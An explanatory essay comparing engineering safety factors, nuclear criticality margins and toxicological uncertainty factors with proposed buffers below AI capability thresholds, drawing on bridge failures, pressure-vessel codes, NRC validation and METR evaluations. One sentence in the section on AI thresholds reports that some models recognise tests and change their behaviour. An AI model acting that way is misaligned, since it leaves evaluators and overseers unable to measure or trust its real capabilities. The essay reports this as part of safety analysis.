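# Safety factors, criticality limits and toxicological uncertainty factors as models for AI capability buffers

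## What is a safety margin, and why propose one for AI capability?

A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the conditions people allow and the point at which something fails or does harm. Engineers build bridges to hold more than the heaviest traffic they expect. Nuclear criticality specialists keep fissile material short of the point at which a chain reaction would sustain itself. Toxicologists set limits on food additives far below the doses that caused no visible harm in laboratory animals.

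Some researchers want the rules for artificial intelligence to include a similar gap, so that developers stop or add safeguards before a system reaches a dangerous level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists safety buffers among the biosafety and nuclear safety tools that could be applied to AI, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises leaving a margin below intolerable levels of ability. How far the comparison holds depends on the purpose of the older margins.

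### Ratios and differences

*Safety Factors and Exposure Limits* (Hansson, 2010) defines a safety factor as the largest burden that people believe a system can take without damage, divided by the largest burden they allow. If the heaviest load allowed on a bridge is 40 tonnes and the engineer chooses a safety factor of 2, the bridge must hold 80 tonnes. Factors of two or three are common for bridges, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). Toxicologists use the same ratio to calculate the dose to allow. They divide the highest tested dose at which a study found no adverse effect (the no-effect level) by an uncertainty factor, traditionally 100, to get a dose they presume safe for people.

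An additive margin is a difference between two values. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) introduces its subject with the three-second rule for motorway driving, under which drivers stay at least three seconds behind the car in front. Air traffic control similarly sets a minimum distance between aircraft. Criticality safety uses k-effective, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the previous one. A chain reaction sustains itself when k-effective reaches 1, so a common limit of 0.95 leaves an additive margin of 0.05.

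(Usage in the literature is loose. Clausen and Cantwell call the three seconds a "safety factor", and Hansson elsewhere keeps "safety margin" for the additive kind alone. "Margin" is the handier word for both.)

Classical decision theory has no obvious place for such rules. Under that theory, a driver would list the possible outcomes of each speed and distance, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the products and choose the option with the highest total. People don't drive this way, and Clausen and Cantwell point out that trying to would distract a driver from the road. The three-second rule already reflects a good deal of knowledge about reaction times and brakes, as well as a judgement about how much delay a driver should accept. It implies that two seconds would be too short for people who react slowly, while four would add more safety than is needed. A margin,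 on this account, is a shortcut for people who lack the probabilities or the time to work with them. It is only as reliable as the experience behind it, which in the case of the three-second rule is a great deal of driving.

### Five ways for a structure to fail

Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* distinguishes two things that safety factors guard against. The first is variability between cases, such as differences in strength between batches of steel or in people's sensitivity to a poison. Someone with enough samples can measure these differences and describe them with a probability distribution. The second is lack of knowledge, which includes the possibility that the model behind the calculation is wrong, an error that testing more samples of steel would not reveal.

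*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) sets out a standard list of five sources of failure in structural engineering, and the distinction appears in that list. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Source of failure | Example for a bridge | Kind | Can engineers give it a probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher loads than foreseen | Lorries grow heavier than the forecast | Variability | Often, except at the extremes |
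| Worse materials than foreseen | A weak batch of steel | Variability | Often, except at the extremes |
| Imperfect theory of the failure mechanism | The formula for metal fatigue is slightly off | Lack of knowledge | Not readily |
| Unknown failure mechanisms | The deck oscillates in a way no designer had considered | Lack of knowledge | No |
| Human error | Someone misplaces a decimal point in the design | Lack of knowledge | Not readily |

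Structures fail at the extremes, where probabilities are hard to estimate. Two probability distributions, such as a gamma and a lognormal, may fit most of the results from a few hundred strength tests equally well but give very different estimates of how often a very weak piece turns up. The tests contain too few very weak pieces to show which estimate is better. Hansson gives this as a major reason why engineers use safety factors even against dangers that they would, in theory, prefer to treat with probabilities.

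The problem is more basic for the other three sources. Hansson writes that it is hard to see how a calculation could correct itself for the possibility that it is wrong. A firm could calculate an error rate from its past designs, but that rate would be of little use for a new type of structure and no use for a failure mechanism that nobody has yet encountered.

Hansson illustrates the point with a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable vessel. According to the risk analysis, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, and the money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should keep the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, and the result would then be a disaster. The obvious objection is that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. Any calculation may be wrong and every precaution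 has a drawback, so someone still has to decide how much reserve is worth having. Hansson acknowledges such drawbacks in his encyclopedia entry with an example from forestry: a tree with a thick trunk survives storms, but it may lose the competition for light to a thinner, taller neighbour.

### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theorists draw a related distinction between risk and uncertainty. *Risk, uncertainty and prophet* (Rakow, 2023) notes that this distinction is commonly credited to a 1921 book by the economist Frank Knight. The probabilities are known in a decision under risk, such as a bet at roulette, but unknown or only partly known in a decision under uncertainty, such as Hansson's example of choosing between two dinner parties. Under uncertainty, the possible outcomes are sometimes unknown as well. Some authors add a third category, decision under ignorance, for cases with no information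 about the probabilities.

The distinction between risk and uncertainty differs slightly from the one between variability and lack of knowledge. Variability and lack of knowledge are sources of error, whereas risk and uncertainty describe what the decision-maker knows. For example, people vary in their sensitivity to a new chemical whether or not anyone has measured that variation, but a regulator who sets a limit before it has been measured is deciding under uncertainty.

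Pure risk hardly exists outside casinos. Hansson concedes that nearly every real decision is made under uncertainty, and that treating it as a decision under risk is a deliberate simplification. Writers also disagree about where to draw the line between the two. *Risk and uncertainty*, a forum post, notes that they variously ask whether we can "have", "know", "express", "estimate" or "quantify" the probabilities. These tests are not equivalent, since anyone can express a probability that an untried technology will end in catastrophe, but it is much harder to show that the number deserves belief.

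Probabilities are still useful to engineers. Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that the two approaches complement each other. Probabilistic analysis helps engineers set priorities and judge whether a precaution has any effect. Safety factors remain necessary for dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

Engineers and toxicologists both have to deal with a mixture of variability and ignorance, with the far ends of distributions, and with countervailing risks, which are the new dangers that a precaution can itself create. Yet Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, found "no signs of previous communication" between the two disciplines. Separate invention of safety margins suggests that the underlying problem is a common one, but it gives no reason to think that a number that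 works in one field will work in another, still less in a third.

### Thresholds and tests for AI

In AI, the counterpart of the breaking load is a capability threshold. This is a level of ability at which a rule requires safeguards or forbids going further. The AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework built on such thresholds. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), these frameworks require the developer to apply stronger security and deployment controls when a model reaches a threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, calls the thresholds "tripwires". Typical thresholds concern help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. A capability buffer is a margin below such a threshold, and some developers' policies already contain one.

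In a capability evaluation, developers or outside testers set a model tasks and record how often it succeeds. The result depends heavily on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities. The difference between the performance they obtain and what the model can do is called the elicitation gap. Because of this gap, METR (2024), a research organisation that specialises in such tests, recommends aiming for a score that reflects what the model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement.

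METR (2024) also tried to estimate how large that gap might be, using 195 moderately easy tasks such as fixing a server or building a small website. METR connected each model to a simple program that let it run commands on a computer. A version of GPT-4 trained only to predict text succeeded on about 5% of the tasks. A later version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, reached 30% with the same program. METR then spent considerable effort on better prompts, better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight candidate actions. The score rose to 38%, an increase small enough to be statistical noise.

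Those results are more than two years old, and METR lists reasons why they could be off in either direction. For example, its staff spent only a day or two trying to get the best performance from the raw model, so the true gap at that stage may be smaller. The jump from 5% to 30% was about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when both had METR's best tools. These figures support the claim that elicitation can matter as much as the version of the model, which is weaker than the claim that it matters much more, which *Frontier Lag* (2026) credits METR with showing. The figures are also somewhat reassuring, since the large gain came from ordinary further training and the elaborate extras added little. METR drew that conclusion tentatively and still expected "substantial headroom".

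The gap may also have a newer cause that is not the testers' fault. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the report's second edition, states that some models can now tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly.

Discussions of model capability often use two measures, effective compute and time horizon. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a new technique achieves with one unit of computation what used to take ten, a model trained with it has ten times as much effective compute as actual compute. Time horizon measures what a model can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model would succeed half the time. This length is a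 measure of task difficulty, not of how long the model can run unattended. Success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and that on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third and always failed on another third.

### Why a prohibition seems to need a buffer

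In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want the prohibition to last until there is strong public support for the work and broad scientific consensus that it can proceed safely and controllably. Superintelligence here means AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who have drafted a treaty for such a prohibition, use a much stricter definition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, where the term means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

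Either way, a rule that forbade only superintelligence would permit every level of capability below it. Developers train a model and then test it, and the new model may be far more capable than the last. Large jumps between tests can happen even if progress is smooth, like the steady exponential rise in time horizons that METR (2026) has measured. If the horizon doubles every *d* months and tests come every *t* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) between tests. If tests are as far apart as the doubling time, one model can pass at just over half the permitted level and the next can exceed the limit.

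*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), by contrast, predicts continuous and uneven improvement, with no clear moment at which AI matches people in general. That point may be recognisable only afterwards, like the start of a recession. This weakens the argument from sudden jumps, but a limit placed exactly at the danger point is still inadequate, because regulators who recognise the crossing only in retrospect will have failed to prevent it. The lack of a clear threshold is also a problem for supporters of a buffer, who need some line from which to measure it.

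The other argument for a margin is that there may be no second attempt. Carmakers tested air bags on dummies of many sizes before introducing them widely around 1990, but the bags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly lightly. Engineers then studied the accidents and reduced the injuries. Scher and colleagues argue that such correction would be impossible with superintelligence, because the hardest control problems are likely to appear only in systems powerful enough that humanity could not recover from a failure. Their draft would therefore halt progress before AI can automate AI research. The premise is contested, and Scher and colleagues themselves report that experts differ, with many putting the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. These estimates are judgements made without a record of past cases.

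Some gap is therefore fairly easy to justify, but its size is hard to set. An engineer who wants a safety factor of 2 can calculate the load at which a girder should break, check the figure by breaking similar girders, and then permit half that load. For AI, the equivalent of the breaking load is unknown. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and they recommend a conservative limit for that reason. In a version of its policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic acknowledges that the exact threshold for some serious capabilities is "not clear at present". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive common thresholds from expected harm. It arrives at a minimum figure for cyberattacks, though important uncertainties remain, and finds less data on biological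 weapons. Measurements are also least reliable at the top of the scale, and METR warns that its time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* suggest, as an example, a limit halfway to the level of a human expert. A good enough test could locate that limit. But expert level is a convenient reference point, and no one has shown that harm begins there, so the size of the safety margin is unknown.

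## How do structural engineers choose a safety factor?

Structural engineers can test materials until they break, and nobody can yet do the equivalent with AI capability. A laboratory pulls samples of steel apart and records the force at which each one fails, which gives the designer a fairly good idea of where failure begins. The safety factor then has to cover whatever those tests leave out.

### From one factor to several

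Builders probably made things stronger than necessary long before anyone put a number on the excess. Hansson dates numerical safety factors to the second half of the nineteenth century. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of the term is from an 1858 textbook by the Scottish engineer William Rankine. In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension.

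*Factors of safety* (Dr. Drang, 2025), a blog post by an engineer whose doctorate was on structural reliability, describes a one-inch wire rope that breaks at 103,400 pounds and carries 20,000 pounds. Its safety factor is the ratio of the two, about 5.2. A rope has basically one way to fail, but a steel beam can bend permanently, roll over sideways, buckle locally where the metal is thin, or tear at its bolts. The engineer has to calculate a factor for each of these, and the smallest one governs the design.

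A single factor also lumps together two different doubts, one about the load and one about the strength. Sometimes the load is easy to predict. A water tank can hold only so much water, whereas an office floor may carry a few desks or a wall of filing cabinets. From the 1960s onwards structural engineers increasingly gave load and strength separate numbers, called partial factors. Clausen and Cantwell give the rule in its simplest form:

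*characteristic load × load factor ≤ characteristic strength ÷ strength factor*

A characteristic value is deliberately pessimistic. For a load, it is commonly the level that 95% of cases stay below, and for a strength, the level that 95% of samples exceed. Both factors are at least 1 and can allow for errors in measurement or in the calculation model. Some codes add a "safety class" that depends on how much people will be in or around the structure. Textbook writers on reliability acknowledge that the scheme loses a lot of information by reducing each distribution to one or two numbers.

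American building codes use a version of this rule. The loading standard ASCE 7 typically multiplies the weight of the building itself by 1.2 and the weight of people and furniture by 1.6, because the building's weight is easier to predict. The steel standard AISC 360 multiplies the calculated bending strength by 0.90. Dr. Drang gives ASCE 7's design load for offices as 50 pounds per square foot. If the floor structure weighs another 50, the beams need a calculated strength of (1.2 × 50 + 1.6 × 50) ÷ 0.90, or about 156 pounds per square foot, which is 1.56 times the total load of 100. The ratio would be 1.63 for a floor structure half as heavy and 1.48 for one twice as heavy, so the margin shrinks as the predictable part of the load grows.

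Designers of transport aircraft still apply one overall factor to the load. Section 25.303 of the US Federal Aviation Regulations sets it at 1.5. The limit load is the largest load designers expect the aircraft to meet in service. The structure has to carry that load without harmful permanent deformation, and 1.5 times that load for at least three seconds without failing. This factor is far below the rope's 5.2. Extra metal in a wing makes the aircraft burn more fuel on every flight, so manufacturers have a strong reason to keep the factor low. They can use a low factor partly because they can test a complete airframe on the ground, whereas builders don't put up a spare office block to test it to destruction.

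### The same factor can hide very different risks

Engineers who want to know what a factor buys can calculate a reliability index, usually written β (beta). The calculation starts from the reserve, which is strength minus load. A part fails when its reserve drops below zero. If load and strength vary independently, the average reserve is the difference between their averages, and the variance of the reserve (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of their variances. The index is the number of standard deviations between the average reserve and zero:

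*β = (mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(variance of strength + variance of load)*

If load and strength are both normally distributed, β determines the probability of failure. Suppose an engineer can buy girders from two mills. The average girder from either mill is twice as strong as the average load requires, but one mill's girders vary more in strength.

| | Consistent mill | Erratic mill |
|---|---|---|
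| Mean load (standard deviation) | 100 (15) | 100 (15) |
| Mean strength (standard deviation) | 200 (20) | 200 (40) |
| Safety factor, mean strength ÷ mean load | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the reserve | 25 | 42.7 |
| β | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Probability of failure | about 3 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100 |

The factor is 2 both times, and the risk differs by a factor of about 300.

Partial factors account for much of this difference because engineers apply them to pessimistic values of load and strength. The characteristic load, which 95% of cases stay below, is about 125. The characteristic strength, which 95% of girders exceed, is about 167 for the consistent mill and 134 for the erratic one. The ratios of strength to load are therefore 1.34 and 1.08. Under a code whose two partial factors multiply to 1.3, the consistent mill's girders would pass and the erratic mill's would fail.

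The erratic mill's girders would need a mean strength of 271, a factor of 2.7, to reach a β of 4.0 if their standard deviation stayed at 40. But the standard deviation may well grow in proportion to strength as the girders are made thicker. If it stays at a fifth of the mean, the required factor is about 5.2. Improving the mill's quality control would probably be cheaper than using that much steel.

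These probabilities depend heavily on the shape of the distributions at their extremes. Suppose load and strength keep the same means and standard deviations but follow lognormal distributions, which cannot go below zero and have a longer tail on the high side. The failure probability then rises from 3 to about 5 in 100,000 for the consistent mill, but falls from about 1 in 100 to 3 in 1,000 for the erratic mill. Assuming the wrong shape can therefore make the estimate too high or too low, and an engineer cannot tell from a few hundred strength tests which shape is right. Measuring the failure rate directly is also impractical, because it would take around 100,000 trials in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than 3 in 100,000.

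Reliability theorists call this problem distribution arbitrariness. Because of it, a failure probability in structural design is best used to compare designs, and few engineers would expect to see that exact rate in service. Hansson quotes a 1993 paper on composite aircraft structures whose author thought reliability methods "much more reasonable" in theory, but expected safety factors to dominate for some time because there were too few data on materials and loads.

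### How experience lowers the number

For most of history, engineers chose safety factors by looking at which structures had stood and which had fallen. Pressure vessels are a well-documented case. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), first published in 1914, limits the stress in a vessel's wall to the metal's breaking stress divided by a design factor. That factor was once 5. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) dates the factor of 4 to the 1950s, and ASME lowered it to 3.5 in 1999. For a steel that breaks at 70,000 pounds per square inch, these changes raised the permitted stress from 14,000 to 17,500 and then to 20,000. Where this limit determines the wall's thickness, the wall can now be about 30% thinner than under the factor of 5.

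The Hendrix Group's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000) attributes ASME's last step to half a century of progress in steelmaking, welding, finding flaws without cutting the metal open, and the science of fracture toughness, which is a material's resistance to the spread of cracks. The change didn't apply to every limit. ASME kept a separate limit, which divides the stress at which the metal starts to stretch permanently by 1.5. It also kept the limits for very hot vessels, whose metal slowly deforms under load.

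The Welding Research Council's reports drew on burst tests, failure records and foreign codes. One report examined how much further the safety factors could be reduced. Its results contributed to proposals for the code's Division 2, a set of alternative rules that require more detailed analysis. The proposals would lower the factor in stages from 3.0 to as little as 1.8, with changes to the design and construction requirements at each stage. ASME lowered the Division 2 factor in 2007, but only to 2.4.

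A manufacturer therefore needs better information and tighter control to use a low factor. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the ASME code uses a factor of 3 for nuclear components and 5 for heating boilers, although a nuclear accident would be far worse than a burst boiler. The notes explain that the code requires fewer quality checks on heating boilers, so their designers have to compensate with thicker metal. The same logic would explain why the Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Safety Section does not let owners of existing vessels recalculate them with the higher stresses that ASME now permits, since later improvements in steelmaking do not strengthen a tank built in 1960.

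Dr. Drang says engineers draw two different lessons from a run of successes. Some conclude that the safety factor works and should stay the same, while others conclude that past designs were wasteful and the factor can be reduced slightly. Burst tests help to decide between these views because they show how much strength is left over. A record of vessels that did not burst is weaker evidence because it doesn't show which part of the margin was in use. Part of the excess may have been protecting against something nobody had listed.

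### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

In 1940 a new suspension bridge over the Tacoma Narrows in Washington State shook apart in a 42-mile-per-hour wind. The investigators concluded that its designer, Leon Moisseiff, had followed the accepted practice of the time.

Moisseiff favoured light, slender bridges, and the Tacoma bridge had a main span of 2,800 feet but only two traffic lanes. Brady compares it with the George Washington Bridge of 1931 in *The 30-year failure cycle*. The Tacoma span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the older bridge. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington. A lighter deck is an improvement by the usual calculation, because the cables have less to carry. But it also has less mass and usually less stiffness to resist swinging in the wind, an effect that suspension bridge designers of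 the time did not calculate.

A safety factor multiplies the loads the designer considered. A factor of 2 or 3 on the weight of traffic or the force of a steady wind gives no particular protection against an oscillation that grows until something breaks. Extra strength might have delayed the collapse, but the bridge needed a stiffer deck, and the engineers who rebuilt it added stiffening trusses.

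Earlier engineers had known that wind could destroy suspension bridges. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those it had destroyed in the early nineteenth century and added diagonal stays and stiffening trusses to his own. These worked so well that his successors stopped thinking about wind-driven motion and came to regard the stays as redundant. By the late 1930s, several new bridges were moving in ways their designers had not expected. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian, wrote in American Scientist (2004) that the engineers who fitted extra cables to these bridges could not agree on where the cables should go. So there was evidence of trouble before Tacoma Narrows opened, but the design rules did not yet account for it.

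### Does each type of bridge grow until it fails?

The engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker argued in 1977 that the Tacoma Narrows collapse was part of a general pattern. They examined 143 structural accidents and picked out a series of major bridge failures. The table lists these failures, with causes taken from Brady and American Scientist.

| Bridge | Year | Type | What brought it down |
|---|---|---|---|
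| Dee, England | 1847 | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | The girders buckled sideways, and the ties that should have helped added to the load on them |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | Truss | Wind, for which the designer had allowed perhaps a fifth of the real force |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Cantilever | Members in compression buckled during construction |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | Suspension | Wind set the deck oscillating |
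| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | Steel box girder | Thin plates buckled because of slight distortions and stresses left by welding |

Sibly and Walker proposed that bridge failures follow a pattern. Engineers develop a design method for a new type of bridge. The method ignores some effect, such as sideways buckling or wind-driven motion, that is too small to matter in the early examples, and those bridges stand. Engineers then use the same method for longer or thinner bridges, and over the years they forget the assumptions behind it. Eventually the ignored effect becomes large enough to determine whether a bridge stands. The designers of the bridges that fell had provided the strength that accepted practice required, but the bridges failed because of "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour".

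The Dee Bridge is a good example of this. Its spans of nearly 100 feet were the longest of their kind. The government inspector who passed it disliked the design, but more or less admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. It fell the next year, just after workers had added gravel to the roadbed.

Other bridges fit less well. None of the Tay Bridge's spans went beyond what engineers had already built. The president of the court of inquiry called the bridge badly designed, constructed and maintained, and a later study of photographs found signs that repeated loading by trains had cracked its fastenings. The Quebec Bridge's main span did set a record, beating the Forth Bridge by almost 100 feet, but a royal commission also found that the project was disorganised and that its chief consultant never visited the site. When bridges had several faults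 like these, a historian looking for a neglected mechanism can usually find one.

The gaps between the failures are 32, 28, 33 and about 30 years, and this regularity has attracted most of the attention. Sibly and Walker offered it as a point for discussion and suggested that knowledge might be lost between generations of engineers. Petroski used the interval to predict a major failure around 2000, most probably of a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck. Cable-stayed spans were getting longer, and several had begun to vibrate unexpectedly.

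No cable-stayed bridge collapsed when the 30-year cycle predicted one would. Petroski pointed instead to two footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris (1999) and the Millennium Bridge in London (2000), whose owners closed them when they swayed as pedestrians crossed. The mechanism fits the pattern well. People push slightly sideways as they walk, and designers had always been able to ignore it, but on these long, light bridges the sway made walkers fall into step, which made the sway worse. Neither bridge fell down, however, and Petroski chose footbridges only after his prediction about cable-stayed bridges had failed. He also excluded the Minneapolis bridge that collapsed in 2007, arguing that its connecting plates were simply too thin. With so much freedom to decide what counts, the 30-year cycle is close to untestable. Sibly and Walker admitted that the interval might be a coincidence,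 but Petroski still defends the cycle and expects its next test around 2030.

The pattern could be true without the cycle, but the evidence for it is about half a dozen bridges that the investigators picked because they had failed. Nobody seems to have counted the bridge types that engineers extended step by step without disaster. Cable-stayed bridges may be one such type, although their engineers saw the vibrations and fitted dampers, as Sibly and Walker would have recommended.

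Overloading and design errors cause a small share of bridge failures. Wardhana and Hadipriono's *Analysis of Recent Bridge Failures in the United States* (2003) covers 503 failures between 1989 and 2000. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail?* reports that water caused 53% of them, including by scour, in which a river washes away the ground under the foundations. Collisions caused 11.7%, overloading 8.8% and design errors 2.6%. Without the 75 failures from the 1993 Mississippi and Missouri floods, the share due to water would still be around 45%, and *Review of Hydraulic Bridge Failures* finds a share of about half in a separate database.

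These figures are compatible with Sibly and Walker's argument, which concerned record-breaking designs, because they cover ordinary bridges with an average age of 52.5 years at failure. Failures through scour, the erosion of soil around a bridge's foundations, resemble Tacoma Narrows in that a stronger girder would do little to prevent them. Inspectors cannot reliably predict them either. In a later study of New York State, 57% of the bridges that failed through scour had been rated stable.

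Sibly and Walker's claim is therefore best taken as a warning supported by a few convincing examples. Even if one doubts the cycle, the Dee and Tacoma Narrows cases show that an unbroken record of success supports a design method only within the range of sizes and proportions where the successes occurred.

### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

Some reliability theorists have wanted to abolish the safety factor. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, a paper in an American civil engineering journal, argues that because strength and load both vary, no single value of the ratio between them has any engineering significance except as a rough average. It proposes the probability of failure, which has a definite meaning, as the only rational measure of safety. The example of the two mills supports this argument, since the engineer could learn almost nothing about the difference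 in risk from the factor of 2. Engineers can also use a probability to compare a structure that falls when one member breaks with one that has members to spare.

The usual reply is that the probability covers only the failures included in the calculation. An engineer could have computed a high β for Tacoma Narrows under its steady loads. Joachim Scheer, who collected bridge failures from around the world, wrote that he found "hardly any case which could have been prevented by more detailed calculation". The Happy Pontist (2010) adds in *Failed Bridges*, a review of Scheer's book, that a 1976 survey reached a similar conclusion. In most of these cases, the designers had never considered what went wrong, or somebody had been reckless.

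This reply gives safety factors only limited support, because a factor of 2 would not have saved Tacoma Narrows either. Safety factors protect against an unforeseen mechanism when it uses up the same reserve of strength as the foreseen ones. If corrosion eats a tenth of a girder's thickness, a girder with twice the necessary strength will survive even if the designer never considered corrosion. Extra strength may not help against mechanisms that work in other ways, such as scour and wind-driven oscillation. Protection against unknown mechanisms therefore depends more on luck than protection against the other four sources of failure that engineers expect a factor to cover.

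An engineer who takes the Bayesian approach, which treats a probability as a degree of belief, can include in the calculation a probability that the model is wrong. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, holds that this approach should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty. But test data can't supply a probability for "something we have not thought of". Two competent engineers may choose values a hundred times apart, and if this probability is larger than the other terms, it determines the result. Including the judgement in the calculation makes it visible but no better founded.

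The same difficulty led Doorn and Hansson to conclude in 2011 that the two approaches are complementary. They argue that in most applications the uncertainties are too great for probabilistic analysis to give an objective probability of failure. The analysis can still help to rank dangers and precautions, because errors common to all the options matter less in a comparison. They defend safety factors for dangers that cannot be given meaningful probabilities, but the scour and oscillation cases suggest that a factor may not be enough against such dangers, even if it is indispensable.

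Practice has largely gone the same way. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) proposed a compromise in which engineers choose a permissible risk and combine it with an "uncertainty factor" for incomplete information and imperfect knowledge. Modern codes use reliability theory in the background, with stricter targets for structures whose failure would do more harm, but most designers never compute a reliability index (β) and instead multiply by partial factors they look up. Vrouwenvelder notes that engineers still add protections that the theory should make unnecessary, such as quality assurance and robustness design, which aims to keep the failure of one part from bringing down the rest.

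## Why is k-effective often held to 0.95 when a chain reaction needs 1?

A bridge designer has to estimate the load at which a girder will break, but a criticality specialist knows that the failure point is a k-effective (k) of exactly 1, whatever the material or the shape of its container. The specialist can't be sure that a particular tank or rack of fuel has the k that a computer calculated for it.

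### Either side of 1

When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons on average. Some of these split other nuclei, while others leak out through the surface or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split.

When k is below 1, the material is subcritical, and each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last. If k is 0.95, a group of 1,000 neutrons shrinks to about 6 after 100 generations. At exactly 1, the material is critical and the number stays constant, as in a reactor running at steady power. At 1.05, the same 1,000 neutrons would grow to more than 130,000 after 100 generations.

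A neutron generation lasts roughly a ten-thousandth of a second in uranium surrounded by water. If every neutron appeared at the moment of fission, a k of only 1.001 would multiply the power more than 20,000 times in one second. Reactors are controllable because some neutrons, about 0.65% for uranium-235, come from the decay of fission products and appear about 13 seconds later on average. While the chain reaction needs these delayed neutrons to keep going, it can grow only as fast as they arrive. At a k of 1.001, the power takes about a minute to rise by a factor of 2.7. Above a k of about 1.0065, the reaction no longer needs the delayed neutrons, and power can increase a thousandfold in well under a second.

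Reactor operators work inside the narrow band above 1 where delayed neutrons keep a uranium reaction slow, and they use control rods to bring k back down. A plant that stores or processes fissile material usually has no such controls, so it has to keep k below 1. The usual margin of 0.05 is nearly eight times as wide as that band.

### From experiments to a limit

Specialists calculate k with computer programs that model the movement of neutrons through the equipment. The programs use measured data on how likely each kind of nucleus is to scatter a neutron, absorb it or split. Either the program or the data may be slightly wrong, so analysts check the results against experiments. Laboratories have built many assemblies that were just critical, and an international handbook describes the best documented of them. Because the true k of each one was 1, any difference between 1 and the calculated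 value is an error. (AI evaluators have little to compare with this, since they know the true capability of very few models independently of a test.)

The NRC's *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* (2001), prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shows how to turn these errors into an upper subcritical limit. This is the highest k that an analyst may calculate for an arrangement and still treat it as subcritical:

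*upper subcritical limit = 1 + bias − bias uncertainty − subcritical margin − range margin*

The bias is the average k calculated for the experiments, minus 1. It is negative if the program tends to underestimate k, which is the dangerous direction. If the program tends to overestimate k, the analyst has to set the bias to zero, because the NRC does not let plants use a positive bias to raise the limit on k. The range margin applies only to designs outside the conditions that the experiments covered.

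The guide works through an example with 25 experiments on uranium mixed with varying amounts of water.

| Step | Change | Limit so far |
|---|---|---|
| k of a critical system | | 1.0000 |
| Bias | −0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| Bias uncertainty | −0.0242 | 0.9756 |
| Subcritical margin | −0.0200 | 0.9556 |
| Range margin | −0.0300 | 0.9256 |

The bias uncertainty is a standard deviation of 0.01056 multiplied by 2.292. The standard deviation combines the scatter among the 25 results with the measurement and calculation errors in each. The multiplier gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of calculations for critical systems would give a k above 0.9756. The multiplier would be 2.911 with ten experiments and 2.065 with fifty, so more experiments can allow a plant a higher limit. A design passes if its calculated k, plus twice the statistical uncertainty of that calculation, stays below the limit in normal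 operation and in every credible abnormal condition.

The average bias in this example is misleadingly small because errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The program gave an average k of about 1.009 for the driest mixtures and 0.987 for the wettest, so it would underestimate k by more than 0.01 at a plant that handled only wet mixtures. The guide therefore also shows how to fit a line through the results and set a limit that varies with the amount of water.

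The calculation in the table also assumes that the 25 results follow a normal distribution. They pass the guide's normality test by 0.0002, and would have failed if the analyst had used a weighted average instead of a simple one. The analyst would then have had to use a method that makes no assumption about the distribution, which would have lowered the limit from 0.9256 to 0.9097. A minor choice about averaging can therefore move the limit by 0.016, which is most of the 0.02 subcritical margin. Structural engineers have the same trouble with the extremes of their distributions, but the consequences are smaller here because the errors are only a few hundredths.

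### Designs outside the validated range

The experiments validate the program for the range of enrichments, chemical forms and amounts of water they cover. A design outside that range needs a larger margin because the analyst has to extrapolate the bias.

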